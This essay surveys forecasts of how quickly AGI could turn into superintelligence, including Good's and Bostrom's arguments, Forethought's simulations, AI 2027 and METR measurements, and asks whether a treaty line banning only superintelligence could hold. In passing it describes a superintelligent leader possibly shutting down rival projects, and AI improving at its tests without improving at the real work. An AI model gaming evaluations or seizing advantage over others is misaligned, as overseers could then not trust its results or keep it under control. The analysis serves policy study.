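# How fast AGI could become superintelligence, and whether a line between them could hold

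## The idea of permitting AGI and prohibiting superintelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches skilled humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, including AI research. Superintelligence is AI that is much better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Forecasters sometimes define a stage between the two, top-expert-level AI, which is at least as good as the top human experts at these tasks.

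Some proposals would let developers build AGI but forbid them to build superintelligence. This requires a threshold in law or treaty, called "the line" here. The usual objection is that AGI could itself do AI research, which would take some developer past the line before anyone could react. Whether the objection succeeds depends partly on the transition time from AGI to superintelligence, which the literature mostly calls "takeoff speed". It also depends on the response time, which is how long regulators or treaty parties need to detect a crossing, decide what to do and stop it. Even if the transition would be fast without rules, the line might still hold, because a rule can change how fast the transition goes.

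### A call to prohibit only the upper level

The best-known call to prohibit superintelligence is the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, which appeared on October 22, 2025. It calls for a ban on development until scientists broadly agree that developers will build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports going ahead. Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) listed among the signatories the Duke and Duchess of Sussex, the political strategist Steve Bannon and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI. By July 2026 the statement had 71,390 signatures, 5,000 of them from a petition by the campaign group Ekō. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed, said it was not a ban "in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures, according to the institute's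 press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026).

The statement does not explicitly permit AGI, but it does not prohibit it either, so a legislature that enacted only the statement's wording would leave AGI legal. Some of the organizers might not welcome that result, because the press release favors controllable tools for specific problems in health, energy and education.

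A prohibition would also have to choose a definition of superintelligence. The statement describes it as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks", while the press release only requires it to outperform all humans at *most* cognitive tasks. A system that beat everyone at two thirds of cognitive tasks would be illegal only under the press release's definition. Definitions of AGI vary too. *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025), also written for the institute, describes AGI as about as capable as a human "across a wide range of domains". A system could meet that description but be a poor AI researcher, and the objection about automated research would then not apply to it.

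*From Slaves to Synths?* (2026), a paper on legal personality, doubts that law can easily define a threshold of likeness to a human mind in computational terms. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) warns that if superintelligence is always the next goal, companies can market each gain as a step toward it while questions of liability and redress go unanswered. Drafters therefore look for something they can measure. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues use the total computation that goes into training a system. This measure is only as good as the link between computation and ability, which changes over time.

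### Good's argument

The idea that AI could improve itself very quickly is older than any of these proposals. The statistician I. J. Good set it out in 1965, in a few sentences that contain four steps:

1. Define an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those intellectual activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
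4. Those machines could design better ones still, and there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind.

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) opens by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Good expected ultraintelligent machines to design all later ones, and he called the first one the last invention that people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. Retellings often omit this condition, though Gizmodo includes it.

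The first three steps are hard to fault because they follow from the definition, but the fourth does not follow from it. A better machine might be only slightly better, and its successor might improve on it by even less. If the second machine improves on the first by 10%, the third on the second by 5%, and each later gain is half the one before, the improvements never end, but no machine is ever more than about 21% better than the first. Good also gave no reason why a generation should take a week rather than a decade. An explosion requires each improvement to make the next one easy enough, and Good assumed that it would.

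Good's argument has another gap when used against a line between AGI and superintelligence. It starts with a machine that already far surpasses everyone at everything, and so is already on the prohibited side. AGI only matches human researchers. If it speeds up research, it does so at first because a developer can run many copies of it, quickly and without rest. Anyone using the argument against the line would then have to show that running many fast copies is enough to produce superintelligence.

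### Bostrom's equation and the three speeds

The philosopher Nick Bostrom tried to fill in what Good had assumed. Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, wrote the rate of improvement as a fraction:

Rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the design effort going into the system, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Bostrom called the expression "merely qualitative", since nobody had said how to measure any of its terms. The transition he describes is also broader than the one from AGI to superintelligence. It starts when a machine equals a representative adult and ends when it vastly exceeds the combined intellect of humanity.

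He sorted transitions by duration and described the possible political responses to each. A slow one takes decades or centuries, long enough for governments to try different approaches in turn, negotiate treaties and design ways to enforce them. A moderate one takes months or years. That leaves time to use existing institutions but not to build new ones, and a state might keep the development secret. A fast one takes minutes, hours or days. People could do only what they had planned in advance, and might notice nothing until it was over.

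Bostrom thought a slow takeoff improbable, partly because recalcitrance, the difficulty of improving the system, might drop near human level. If a project had been held back by one missing insight, finding it could lift the machine well past people at once. A machine that read as well as a ten-year-old, but at electronic speed, could master the Library of Congress within weeks. A project could also buy more computers and run more copies. Meanwhile, optimization power, the effort put into improving the system, would grow, at first because a promising machine attracts money and researchers. After a later point that Bostrom called the crossover, most of the improvement would come from the system's own work.

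He illustrated the feedback with two calculations. In the simpler one, the system supplies all the design effort, so optimization power equals its intelligence *I*, and recalcitrance stays constant. Intelligence then grows exponentially, with a fixed doubling time. In the second, recalcitrance is inversely proportional to intelligence. Outside effort *c* doubles the system's capacity every 18 months until the crossover, after which intelligence grows at a rate of (*c* + *I*) × *I*. The next doubling takes 7.5 months, and a thousandfold gain takes just under 18. By the same equation, the first tenfold gain takes about 15.5 months and the remaining hundredfold takes ten or eleven weeks.

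These results depend almost entirely on assumptions about recalcitrance. If the system does all its own design work and recalcitrance varies as *I* to the power *a*, each doubling of intelligence takes 2 to the power *a* times as long as the previous one. When *a* is below zero, doublings come faster and faster. When *a* is 1, each doubling takes twice as long as the last, so the system improves only linearly. Bostrom gave reasons to expect low or falling recalcitrance around human level, but he did not measure it. He conceded that the shape of the curve there "is not yet well characterized" and that nobody could exclude a slow transition.

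Some early readers found Bostrom's case weaker than he did. In *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading group's discussion of the chapter, one participant doubted that a project would reach human level before it had bought the cheap hardware available and had its system read the internet, since both would have helped it get there. Another complained that Bostrom never said how much optimization power would grow, or where the crossover lay. Developers did train language models on much of the public web long before those models could do research, which supports the point about reading. The point about hardware is weaker, because a developer with enough chips to train an AGI can use the same chips to run a great many copies of it, so some of Bostrom's overhang would remain.

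### The argument that the line is unstable

Good and Bostrom were writing about what machines would do, not about prohibitions. To turn their arguments into an objection to the line, one has to add a claim about institutions:

1. The AI that the rule permits can do AI research.
2. Automated research is fast, so the transition time is short.
3. The response time is longer than the transition time.
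4. Therefore some developer passes the line before anyone can stop it.

Premise 1 is true by definition if AGI includes the ability to do AI research. Premise 2 relies on the arguments of Good and Bostrom, and so has the gap that both left open. Scher and colleagues accept a version of this premise, expecting that AI that conducts AI research could produce substantially superhuman AI within months or a few years. But a three-month transition would put very different demands on a regulator than a three-year one, and premise 3 may hold for only one of them.

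Less has been written about premise 3. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) roughly illustrates it by suggesting that if automation made development 30 times faster, people might need 30 or more times as many hours of review to keep up. No measurement supports that assumed proportion, and reviewers could also use AI, but the example explains why oversight that is adequate today might fall behind. Bostrom's remarks on the moderate transition are relevant to how quickly governments could respond. If governments can apply existing institutions but have no time to create new ones, their response time depends heavily on what they set up beforehand. An inspectorate already working in the data centers, with authority to halt a training run, could act in days, while governments that had to negotiate that authority after the crossing might need years.

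The conclusion also depends on an unstated assumption that research would move about as fast under the rule as without it. Premise 2 describes unrestricted research, while the conclusion concerns a world with a rule. If the rule bans only superintelligence itself, research may move at much the same speed. If it also limits the chips available for research, or what AGI may work on, research could be much slower.

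### Three ways a line can fail

"Overrun" covers several different events, and speed matters more to some than to others.

**Overshoot** happens when a developer means to stay below the line but passes it before anyone notices. It is the failure most directly tied to a fast transition. Bostrom imagined a system that has a set of specialized techniques and a separate capacity for general reasoning, and always uses whichever gives the better answer. While general reasoning is the weaker of the two, improvements in it have no visible effect. Once it overtakes the specialized techniques, the whole system starts to improve quickly, even though the effort going in hasn't changed. A participant in *Superintelligence 6* objected that this shows only how people could mistake low recalcitrance (resistance to improvement) for high. That mistake is the problem for a regulator, because tests would show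 a plateau until shortly before the system crossed the line.

In a **breakaway**, a party deliberately crosses the line, either in secret or by leaving the agreement. What it gains depends on its lead. In an example of Bostrom's, the transition takes a year, with nine months before the crossover, and one project starts six months ahead of its rival. The leader reaches strong superintelligence three months before the rival reaches the crossover, and might then be able to shut the rival down. A six-month lead is plausible. Bostrom found gaps of one to 60 months between the leader and its nearest follower in six strategic technologies of the twentieth century, including the fission bomb and the satellite. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. A fast transition makes breaking away more tempting, since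 a small head start could decide the outcome. Success also depends on whether the other parties can find the project and stop it.

**Erosion** happens when training takes fewer resources over time, until ordinary activity reaches a level that the line was meant to exclude. This is the weakness of a line that limits computation, because the same computation yields a more capable system as algorithms and data improve. Human researchers could bring this about over several years without breaking the rules or getting help from AGI. A slow transition therefore gives less protection against erosion than against overshoot. For this reason, Scher and colleagues would restrict research into better algorithms as well as computation.

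### Where the disagreements fall

Most of the technical dispute is about premise 2. Some argue that the transition would happen within months, because AIs doing research would be numerous and fast enough to make up for the research getting harder. Others expect it to take longer, either because good ideas get harder to find or because experiments would still have to wait for chips.

Defenders of an enforceable line can stay out of that dispute. They can accept that an unregulated transition would be fast but deny that a regulated one would be, or they can challenge premise 3 by proposing to build the monitoring in advance. Scher and colleagues respond to the objection by drawing the line earlier. Their agreement would halt development before anyone creates AGI that could automate AI research, which would make premise 1 false. It would also prohibit AGI as defined here, so it is considerably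 stricter than a ban on superintelligence alone.

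## The case that automated research would take months

Good and Bostrom argued that AI might improve itself quickly, but they had no measure of how hard those improvements would be. Since 2023 a small group of forecasters has tried to estimate that difficulty from records of how fast algorithms improved and how many researchers it took. The forecasters admit that their results are rough, but all of them find a transition of about a year plausible, and some think it likely.

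### Davidson's model of effective compute

In a 2023 report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson modeled the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and AI that could automate all of them. His headline figure therefore measures the approach to AGI, a longer period than the one from AGI to superintelligence.

Davidson estimated how long it would take to get from the 20% system to AGI by dividing the gap in effective compute by the speed at which effective compute would grow. Effective compute is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. His best guess was that training AGI would take 10,000 times as much effective compute as training the 20% system, though he thought anything from ten times to 100 million times was plausible.

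Davidson estimated that with human effort alone, effective compute in the largest training run would grow about tenfold every two years, so closing a 10,000-fold gap would take eight years. But AI that can do some of the work speeds up research on algorithms and chips. It also enlarges the economy, which makes more money available for training. With these feedback loops included, his best-guess case took about five years. He then ran the model many times with inputs drawn at random from their plausible ranges. Among runs that reached full automation by 2100, the median took 2.9 years. One in ten took 0.8 years or less, and one in ten took 12.5 years or more.

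The same model's median date for AGI was 2043, which now looks late. Compute and algorithms have both advanced faster than Davidson expected, and according to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), his model puts AGI in the late 2020s or early 2030s when updated with newer data.

Davidson's best guess was that the step from AGI to superintelligence would take less than a year. He reasoned that AGI would increase the effort going into software research more than tenfold, and that software efficiency was already doubling about once a year. If progress sped up in proportion to effort, efficiency would double at least ten times in a year, a gain of at least a thousandfold. The speedup could be much smaller, because researchers duplicate each other's work and the easy improvements run out.

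### Whether progress would keep accelerating

In March 2025, Eth and Davidson took up that problem by asking whether AI progress could keep accelerating with a fixed stock of chips, which they called a software intelligence explosion. Once AI does all the research, better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, or more capable ones, and these improve the software again. But each improvement is harder to find than the one before. Which effect is stronger depends on the returns to software research, *r*, the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

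In the simplest version, each doubling of software doubles the AI workforce. If *r* is 1, the next doubling of software also requires twice as much effort, so it takes as long as the last. If *r* is 2, the required effort rises by about 41% while the workforce doubles, so the next doubling takes about 71% as long. If *r* is 0.5, the required effort quadruples, so the next doubling takes twice as long. Progress therefore speeds up when *r* is above 1 and slows when it is below.

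History gives some evidence about *r*. If algorithms became twice as efficient 1.4 times over while the number of researchers doubled once, *r* was about 1.4. Eth and Davidson concluded that software had probably improved faster than research effort had grown, which would put *r* above 1. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), which Davidson wrote with Houlden, starts from the research group Epoch AI's estimate for computer vision and adjusts it five times:

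| Consideration | Running estimate of *r* |
|---|---|
| Historical gains in training efficiency for computer vision | 1.4 |
| Efficient training also makes AI more capable | 2.8 |
| Fine-tuning, prompting and other gains after training | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get larger hardware to design new algorithms for | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse in the years before full automation | 1.2 |

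The final figure is only slightly above the threshold, and it depends on judgment at almost every step. In the second row, Forethought chose to multiply by 2 because small machine-learning experiments suggested 1.7 and studies of human productivity suggested 2.5. Without that row, the chain ends at around 0.6, which would mean progress slows down. Forethought also made a separate estimate that counts only how efficiently AI runs, and got between 1 and 2, but did not apply the later downward corrections to it. Epoch's estimates for other kinds of software range from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for problem-solving programs. Forethought ended up with a range of 0.4 to 3.6, and about a 60% chance that progress would at first accelerate.

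### Forethought's simulation

The value of *r* determines whether progress accelerates, but not how fast it is going to begin with or when it stops. To work these out, Forethought simulated what happens after AI takes over all of a company's AI research. The model has three equations:

Rate of change of *S* = *a* × *R*^λ × *S*^(1 − β)

*R* = (*bL*)^α × (*cC*)^(1 − α)

*L* = *dS*

Here *S* is the level of software, *R* the total research input, *L* the labor of AI researchers and *C* the compute for experiments, which stays constant. The constants *a* to *d* fit the model to its starting speed. The exponent λ is below 1 because researchers working in parallel hinder each other, and β measures how quickly improvements become harder to find. The exponent α is the weight of labor relative to compute. The third equation creates a feedback loop by making AI labor grow with software.

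Combining the equations gives a software growth rate proportional to *S*^(λα − β). Growth accelerates if λα is larger than β, and *r* is λα/β. The median values are 0.6 for λ, 0.5 for α and 0.25 for β, so λα is 0.3 and *r* is 1.2. Each doubling then takes 2^(−0.05) times as long as the previous one, or is about 3.5% faster. The exponent λα − β is the same kind as the one in Bostrom's equation, and Forethought's median puts it just above zero, the threshold for explosive growth.

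The second input is the **initial speed-up**, meaning how much faster software improves as soon as AI takes over. Forethought imagined replacing each human researcher with 30 equally capable AIs that each think 30 times as fast, a 900-fold increase in labor. In the equations, having 30 times as many researchers makes progress 2.8 times faster, and having them think 30 times as fast makes it another 5.5 times faster, for a combined speed-up of about 15. Five AI researchers considered the same hypothetical. Their answers implied a speed-up of about 10 when they were asked for an overall figure, and 28 when they were asked about each source of gains separately. Forethought used a lower figure, a median of 8 with a range of 2 to 32, because earlier AI would already have found some of the easy improvements.

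The third input is a **ceiling** on how efficient software can become. In the simulation, *r* falls with every doubling and reaches zero at the ceiling. Forethought assumed that training the first fully automated researcher takes 10^28 operations, against about 10^24 for what a person learns in 30 years. Matching human learning would then be a 10,000-fold gain in efficiency, give or take a factor of 100. Forethought also guessed how much more efficient an ideal learner could be than the brain. People, for example, see little data for the size of their brains and spend much of their lives learning things unrelated to AI research. Together, these estimates put the ceiling 6 to 16 factors of ten above the starting point, equivalent to 6 to 16 years of recent AI progress. Forethought considers this input especially uncertain.

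Across thousands of combinations of values, these ranges gave a 57% chance of at least three years of AI progress within one year, and an 18% chance of at least ten. Forethought rounds these to 60% and 20%. The chance of three years of progress within four months was about 40%. A variant in which AI takes over research gradually gave similar odds of three years of progress in one year, but raised the odds of ten years of progress to 32%. Thirty years of progress in one year would require a new paradigm or an implausibly distant ceiling.

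The median case can be worked out by hand. "Three years of progress" means three years at the recent rate from chips and software combined, or about a thousandfold increase in effective compute. Forethought attributes half of recent progress to software, so with chips held constant, the same progress requires six years' worth of software gains at the recent rate. If a doubling means any improvement as useful as running twice as many AI researchers, software has recently doubled about every three months, so six years' worth is 24 doublings. An eightfold speed-up cuts each doubling from three months to about 11 days, so all 24 take nine months.

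Acceleration saves much less time than the initial jump, which had already cut the 24 doublings from 72 months to nine. If *r* stayed at 1.2, they would take about six months, and in the full model *r* falls along the way, so the saving is smaller. Even if *r* were 0.8, so that every doubling took longer than the last, three years of progress would take only about 17 months, ignoring the ceiling. A fast transition therefore doesn't require an intelligence explosion in the strict sense. But if *r* were 0.4, each doubling would take 37% longer than the one before, and progress would soon stall.

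The initial speed-up matters just as much. With a speed-up of 2 and no further acceleration, the same progress takes three years, and with a speed-up of 32 it takes a little over two months. The size of the initial speed-up depends on how many AI researchers a developer can run and how fast they think, and both depend on chips.

None of this shows how much progress separates AGI from superintelligence. The model's output is effective compute, and someone has to judge how capable a given amount of it would make AI. Forethought notes that the first ChatGPT came three years after GPT-2, a language model from 2019. It also cites the researcher Ryan Greenblatt's estimate that a millionfold increase in effective compute might take a company from 30,000 AIs at the level of top experts to 30 million superintelligent ones, thinking four times as fast. But a millionfold increase is six years of progress,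 and Forethought's 60% is for three years. The starting point doesn't quite match AGI either, since an AI could automate AI research while remaining weak at law or medicine.

### AI 2027 and its revisions

The best-known forecast of a fast transition came from a different method. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, told a detailed story of AI development in which 2027 was the single most likely year for AGI, although their median dates were somewhat later. A technical supplement, AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast*, divides the transition into four milestones:

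1. A **superhuman coder** does the coding in AI research as well as the best human coder, but faster, and cheaply enough to run in many copies.
2. A **superhuman AI researcher** does the same for the whole job of the best human AI researcher.
3. A **superintelligent AI researcher** is vastly better than the best human researchers. Its lead over the second milestone is twice that milestone's lead over the median researcher at an AI company.
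4. **Artificial superintelligence** is vastly better than the best human at every cognitive task.

In the scenario, getting from the first milestone to superintelligence takes 13 months, with the third milestone reached after about eight. To get such figures, the forecasters estimated how long each gap would take if only humans did the research, and how much AI would speed up the work. They expected superhuman coders to make progress five times as fast, so a gap that would take humans four years would close in under ten months. For the superhuman researcher, defined as very numerous and fast, they estimated a multiplier of 417. At that speed, a century of human work would take about three months, so even a large error in the human-only estimate would add little time if the multiplier is right.

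Forethought's method estimates gains in efficiency, which avoids guessing how long people would take to invent superintelligence but doesn't show when AI would reach it. AI 2027 does forecast when AI would reach superintelligence, but it relies on forecasters' estimates of how long humans would need to invent it, which nobody has done. By a rough calculation, Forethought's model gives about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion faster than AI 2027's median.

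The AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, has since become less confident that the transition would be so fast. In December 2025 it replaced the scenario's model with one centered on "research taste", the skill of choosing which experiments to run and learning from the results. The group argues that once coding is automated and experiments have to wait for chips, further gains come mostly from choosing experiments better. The pace then depends on whether AI's taste improves faster than good ideas get harder to find. In the median case it does not, and each doubling of research speed would take 20% longer than the last if taste were the only thing improving. In the AI 2027 model, each doubling took about 30% less time than the last.

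The new model also includes growth in the supply of chips, so a transition can still be fast without that feedback. It gave a 38% chance of a transition at least as fast as the old median. Eli Lifland, a co-author, gave a 30% chance of going from automated coding to superintelligence within a year and a 60% chance within three years. The model's own figures were 26% and 43%. His are higher mainly because the model leaves out AI's effect on chip design, chip production and the wider economy. His colleague Daniel Kokotajlo trusted the model more on when the transition would start than on how fast it would go. He thought disputes over how to model the transition mattered more than the values of particular inputs, and he expected little evidence within a year to settle those disputes.

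In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) also accounted for the time a developer needs to train a new model before it benefits from better algorithms, which made very fast transitions less likely. Brendan Halstead's own forecast also included a 25% chance that unknown delays would make the period from automated coding to top-expert-level AI last at least six months.

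*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) also compared the scenario with events, and found in February that progress on measurable predictions was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. By August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* put it at roughly 70 to 90%. If the whole transition ran at 75% of the scenario's pace, its 13 months would become about 17. These comparisons are a weak test of the transition itself, because all the predictions that could be checked concern the years leading up to it.

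In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reported that everyone in the group now thought a superhuman AI researcher likely in 2027, after new evidence suggested that AI was already speeding up research more than they had expected. An earlier start to the transition could also make it shorter. In the December 2025 model, feedback was at least as strong as AI 2027's in 17% of all simulations, but in 35% of those that reached superhuman coding in 2027. Kokotajlo was not sure that this link was real, since the first automated researchers would have more chips to use if the transition started later. Paul Christiano, who once wrote a leading argument for a slow takeoff, now expects very rapid progress very soon, according to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

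All of these estimates assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development. Forethought assumes that developers never pause to understand what their systems are doing, check their safety or assess legal risk. Since August, the AI Futures Project has explicitly forecast what happens if development goes as fast as technically feasible.

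## The case for a slower transition, and the measurements so far

Forecasts of a fast transition assume that huge numbers of AI systems working as researchers would make research many times faster. Skeptics doubt this because research also takes chips and calendar time, and because some abilities may require experience that AI cannot get in a data center. In 2026, AI companies and outside evaluators began to publish measurements of how much AI speeds up research.

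### Experiments and chips

A company with a fixed stock of chips and unlimited AI researchers would have far more ideas than it could test. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, writing for Epoch AI in 2025, argued that this could end a software intelligence explosion early. They relied on a production function that economists use for two inputs that only partly replace each other:

*Y* = [*a* × *K*^ρ + (1 − *a*) × *L*^ρ]^(1/ρ)

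Here *Y* is the pace of software progress, *K* the compute for experiments and *L* the research labor, each equal to 1 today. The weight *a* reflects how much compute matters relative to labor. The elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − ρ), measures how easily one input replaces the other. If the elasticity is below 1, ρ is negative, so *L*^ρ shrinks toward zero as labor grows, and *Y* cannot exceed *a*^(1/ρ). With equal weights, this ceiling is 2 at an elasticity of 0.5 (ρ = −1) and 32 at an elasticity of 0.83 (ρ = −0.2).

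The table also gives the speed with 900 times as much labor, the increase in Forethought's thought experiment, ignoring duplicated work.

| Elasticity of substitution | Research speed with 900 times the labor | Ceiling with unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 10 | 32 |
| 0.91 | 17 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 30 | none |

Erdil and Barnett pointed to an estimate of 0.7 for the elasticity of substitution between labor and capital in American manufacturing. At that value, they argued, an explosion would fizzle out before efficiency had improved tenfold. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) reconstructs their argument as limiting software progress to about six times today's pace. A company that could sustain that pace would make six years of software gains in one year. But improvements get harder to find, so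 a company close to its ceiling would gradually slow down.

Tom Davidson, who wrote Forethought's reply, doubts that figures from manufacturing apply to AI research. Economists usually estimate the elasticity where the ratio of labor to capital varies by a factor of about two, while automated research could change that ratio by a factor of thousands. Their estimates cover additional workers but not smarter or faster ones. Estimates over longer periods are also closer to 1, perhaps because firms have time to reorganize around whichever input is plentiful. Fast-thinking AIs might reorganize a laboratory within weeks.

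Davidson also argues that research needs experiments rather than chips themselves. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. A skeptic can answer that the useful experiments are those close in size to the largest training runs, and that better algorithms don't reduce the compute these experiments need relative to those runs. Davidson responds that algorithms kept improving over the past decade even though training runs grew faster than the supply of chips, which reduced the number of such experiments the world could run.

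That is good evidence against a strict need for near-frontier experiments. But training runs were growing throughout that decade, and some algorithms may become useful only at a larger scale. If so, progress could slow once the supply of chips stopped growing. Davidson (2026) leaves this possibility open in *Updates from METR report*.

The weights matter as much as the elasticity. Equal weights imply that 1% more labor would help as much today as 1% more compute. There is no particular reason to expect that, since companies have expanded compute much faster than staff. At an elasticity of 0.71, the ceiling is 32 if compute has a weight of one quarter, but only 2 if its weight is three quarters.

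Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity from AI companies' choices. They assembled 27 company-years of data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, and examined how the ratio of compute to staff changed as chips became cheaper relative to researchers. Their baseline estimate was 2.58, which implies no ceiling. When they replaced raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run, the estimate was −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

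The two estimates disagree because one uses the price of a unit of computation and the other uses the price of a near-frontier experiment. Companies spent a growing share of their research money on compute. Computation was getting cheaper, so in the first estimate this looks like substitution of chips for people. The price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages, so in the second the same spending looks unavoidable. Whitfill and Wu lacked figures for research compute and assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption keeps the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong.

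Forethought tentatively concluded that the elasticity probably lies between 0.83 and 1, in which case the ceiling would matter little until AI labor had grown enormously. Davidson gave a 10 to 40% chance that, without new hardware, effective compute would grow at least 100,000-fold within a year, about as much as in five years of recent progress. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, with a median date of 2040 for full automation. His 20% also reflects the chance that automation comes too late for an explosion by then, so he and Davidson may not disagree much about what would follow automation.

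### Training runs and experience of the world

Training new models also takes time, which is why the AI Futures Project lowered its probability of very fast transitions in its August revision. Outside estimates reported in a discussion thread, *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), are that the largest training runs take three to four months. If each run takes three months, only four generations fit in a year.

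But developers could shorten training runs. If algorithms become four times as efficient, a developer can halve the length of a run and still double its effective compute. Forethought also notes that some improvements, such as better scaffolding (the software that lets a model use tools and organize its work), need no compute-heavy experiments. Retraining is therefore a stronger objection to a transition of a few weeks than to one of a year.

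*The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) accepts that AI may soon automate AI research, but denies that general superintelligence would quickly follow. Reed argues that AI gets good at what it can practice. Programming is unusual because the internet contains the work itself, as code. For running a company or negotiating a ceasefire, the internet mostly contains descriptions and advice, and learning from those is like learning chess from commentary without seeing any games.

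Reed argues that neither more efficient learning nor simulation would help where the data don't exist. Researchers inside a data center could not check a simulation against reality, and nobody knows how customers or voters will react until someone acts. An isolated AI might therefore get better at its tests without getting better at the work. For example, Reed notes that human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a programming benchmark.

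Reed's objection is strongest against a system that has mastered only AI research. AGI in the broader sense used here would have much of this experience before the transition began. Companies would also be deploying it widely, which is how Reed expects the missing data to arrive. Some feedback would still be slow, because clinical trials and elections would take as long as they do now. AI could become far better than people at mathematics or hacking, where it can check its own results, without meeting the definition of superintelligence.

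### Why automating tasks may not be enough

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) separates two kinds of progress that most models combine. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do. Efficiency is how much work on those tasks a given amount of computing yields. If only efficiency improves, human researchers become the bottleneck on the tasks AI can't do. Improving only capability spreads a fixed stock of chips over more tasks without increasing the total amount of AI labor.

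A software intelligence explosion requires both kinds of progress to outpace the rising difficulty of research. Tadepalli expresses each requirement as a ratio that must exceed 1. For efficiency, the ratio is the growth rate of efficiency divided by that of research staff, or 0.92/0.86 = 1.07. This ratio is Forethought's *r* applied to the cost of running AI.

The capability ratio depends on the time horizon, a measure from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. Tadepalli used the spread of task lengths in METR's tests to estimate that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that still needs people. After removing the part of the trend that came from more training compute, Tadepalli got a capability ratio of 3.45.

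Both ratios exceeded 1 in 49% of 200,000 simulations, and efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80%. Tadepalli warns against reading 49% as the probability of an explosion. The model also leaves out compute for experiments, so it does not test Erdil and Barnett's objection.

In Tadepalli's model, knowing exactly how fast efficiency is improving would remove 45% of the uncertainty about an explosion, while knowing the exact growth rate of time horizons would remove almost none, because capability is already growing fast enough in most simulations.

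### How much of the work AI does

The most common measurement is how much faster AI makes programmers. METR found in one study that AI made developers 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast, but thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. Anthropic's staff gave much higher estimates in an April 2026 survey, with a geometric mean of 4, up from 1.25 seven months earlier. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project weighed these and other estimates and settled on a factor of 2.

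Staff surveys are weak evidence of how large the speed-up is. METR (2026) criticized Anthropic's use of a staff survey in its February 2026 risk report, citing the sample size, the coarse questions and their framing, and earlier METR research that found people answer such questions inaccurately. The increase from one survey to the next is somewhat more informative, because if staff exaggerated by the same factor both times, their work still sped up a great deal.

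Even an accurate figure for how much AI speeds up coding would overstate its effect on research. If a researcher spends half the day coding, making that work four times as fast makes the whole job only 1.6 times as fast, and instantaneous coding would only double the overall speed. Researchers can shift toward projects that need more code, but the additional code may be worth less. Thomas Kwa, who has modeled Anthropic's reported increase in code output, notes that a strict bottleneck elsewhere would limit even the amount of code people produce.

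OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) provides more direct evidence on automation, based on tasks that the company's researchers gave to coding agents. OpenAI estimated that in October, agents working without human help completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Success rates also varied widely by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs and serves models, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). These figures concern real research work, but researchers choose what to delegate, so the rates don't show the share of all research at OpenAI that AI can do.

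METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, and that public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Using this faster trend in Tadepalli's formula would raise the capability ratio from 3.45 to about 4.1 but leave the efficiency ratio at 1.07.

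Long task horizons on benchmarks also don't carry over fully to everyday work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared estimates based on METR's benchmark with the length of tasks that AI completed 80% of the time inside two companies. The benchmark-based estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The gap is large, though the exact ratios are uncertain because the comparison depends on converting scores between different tests.

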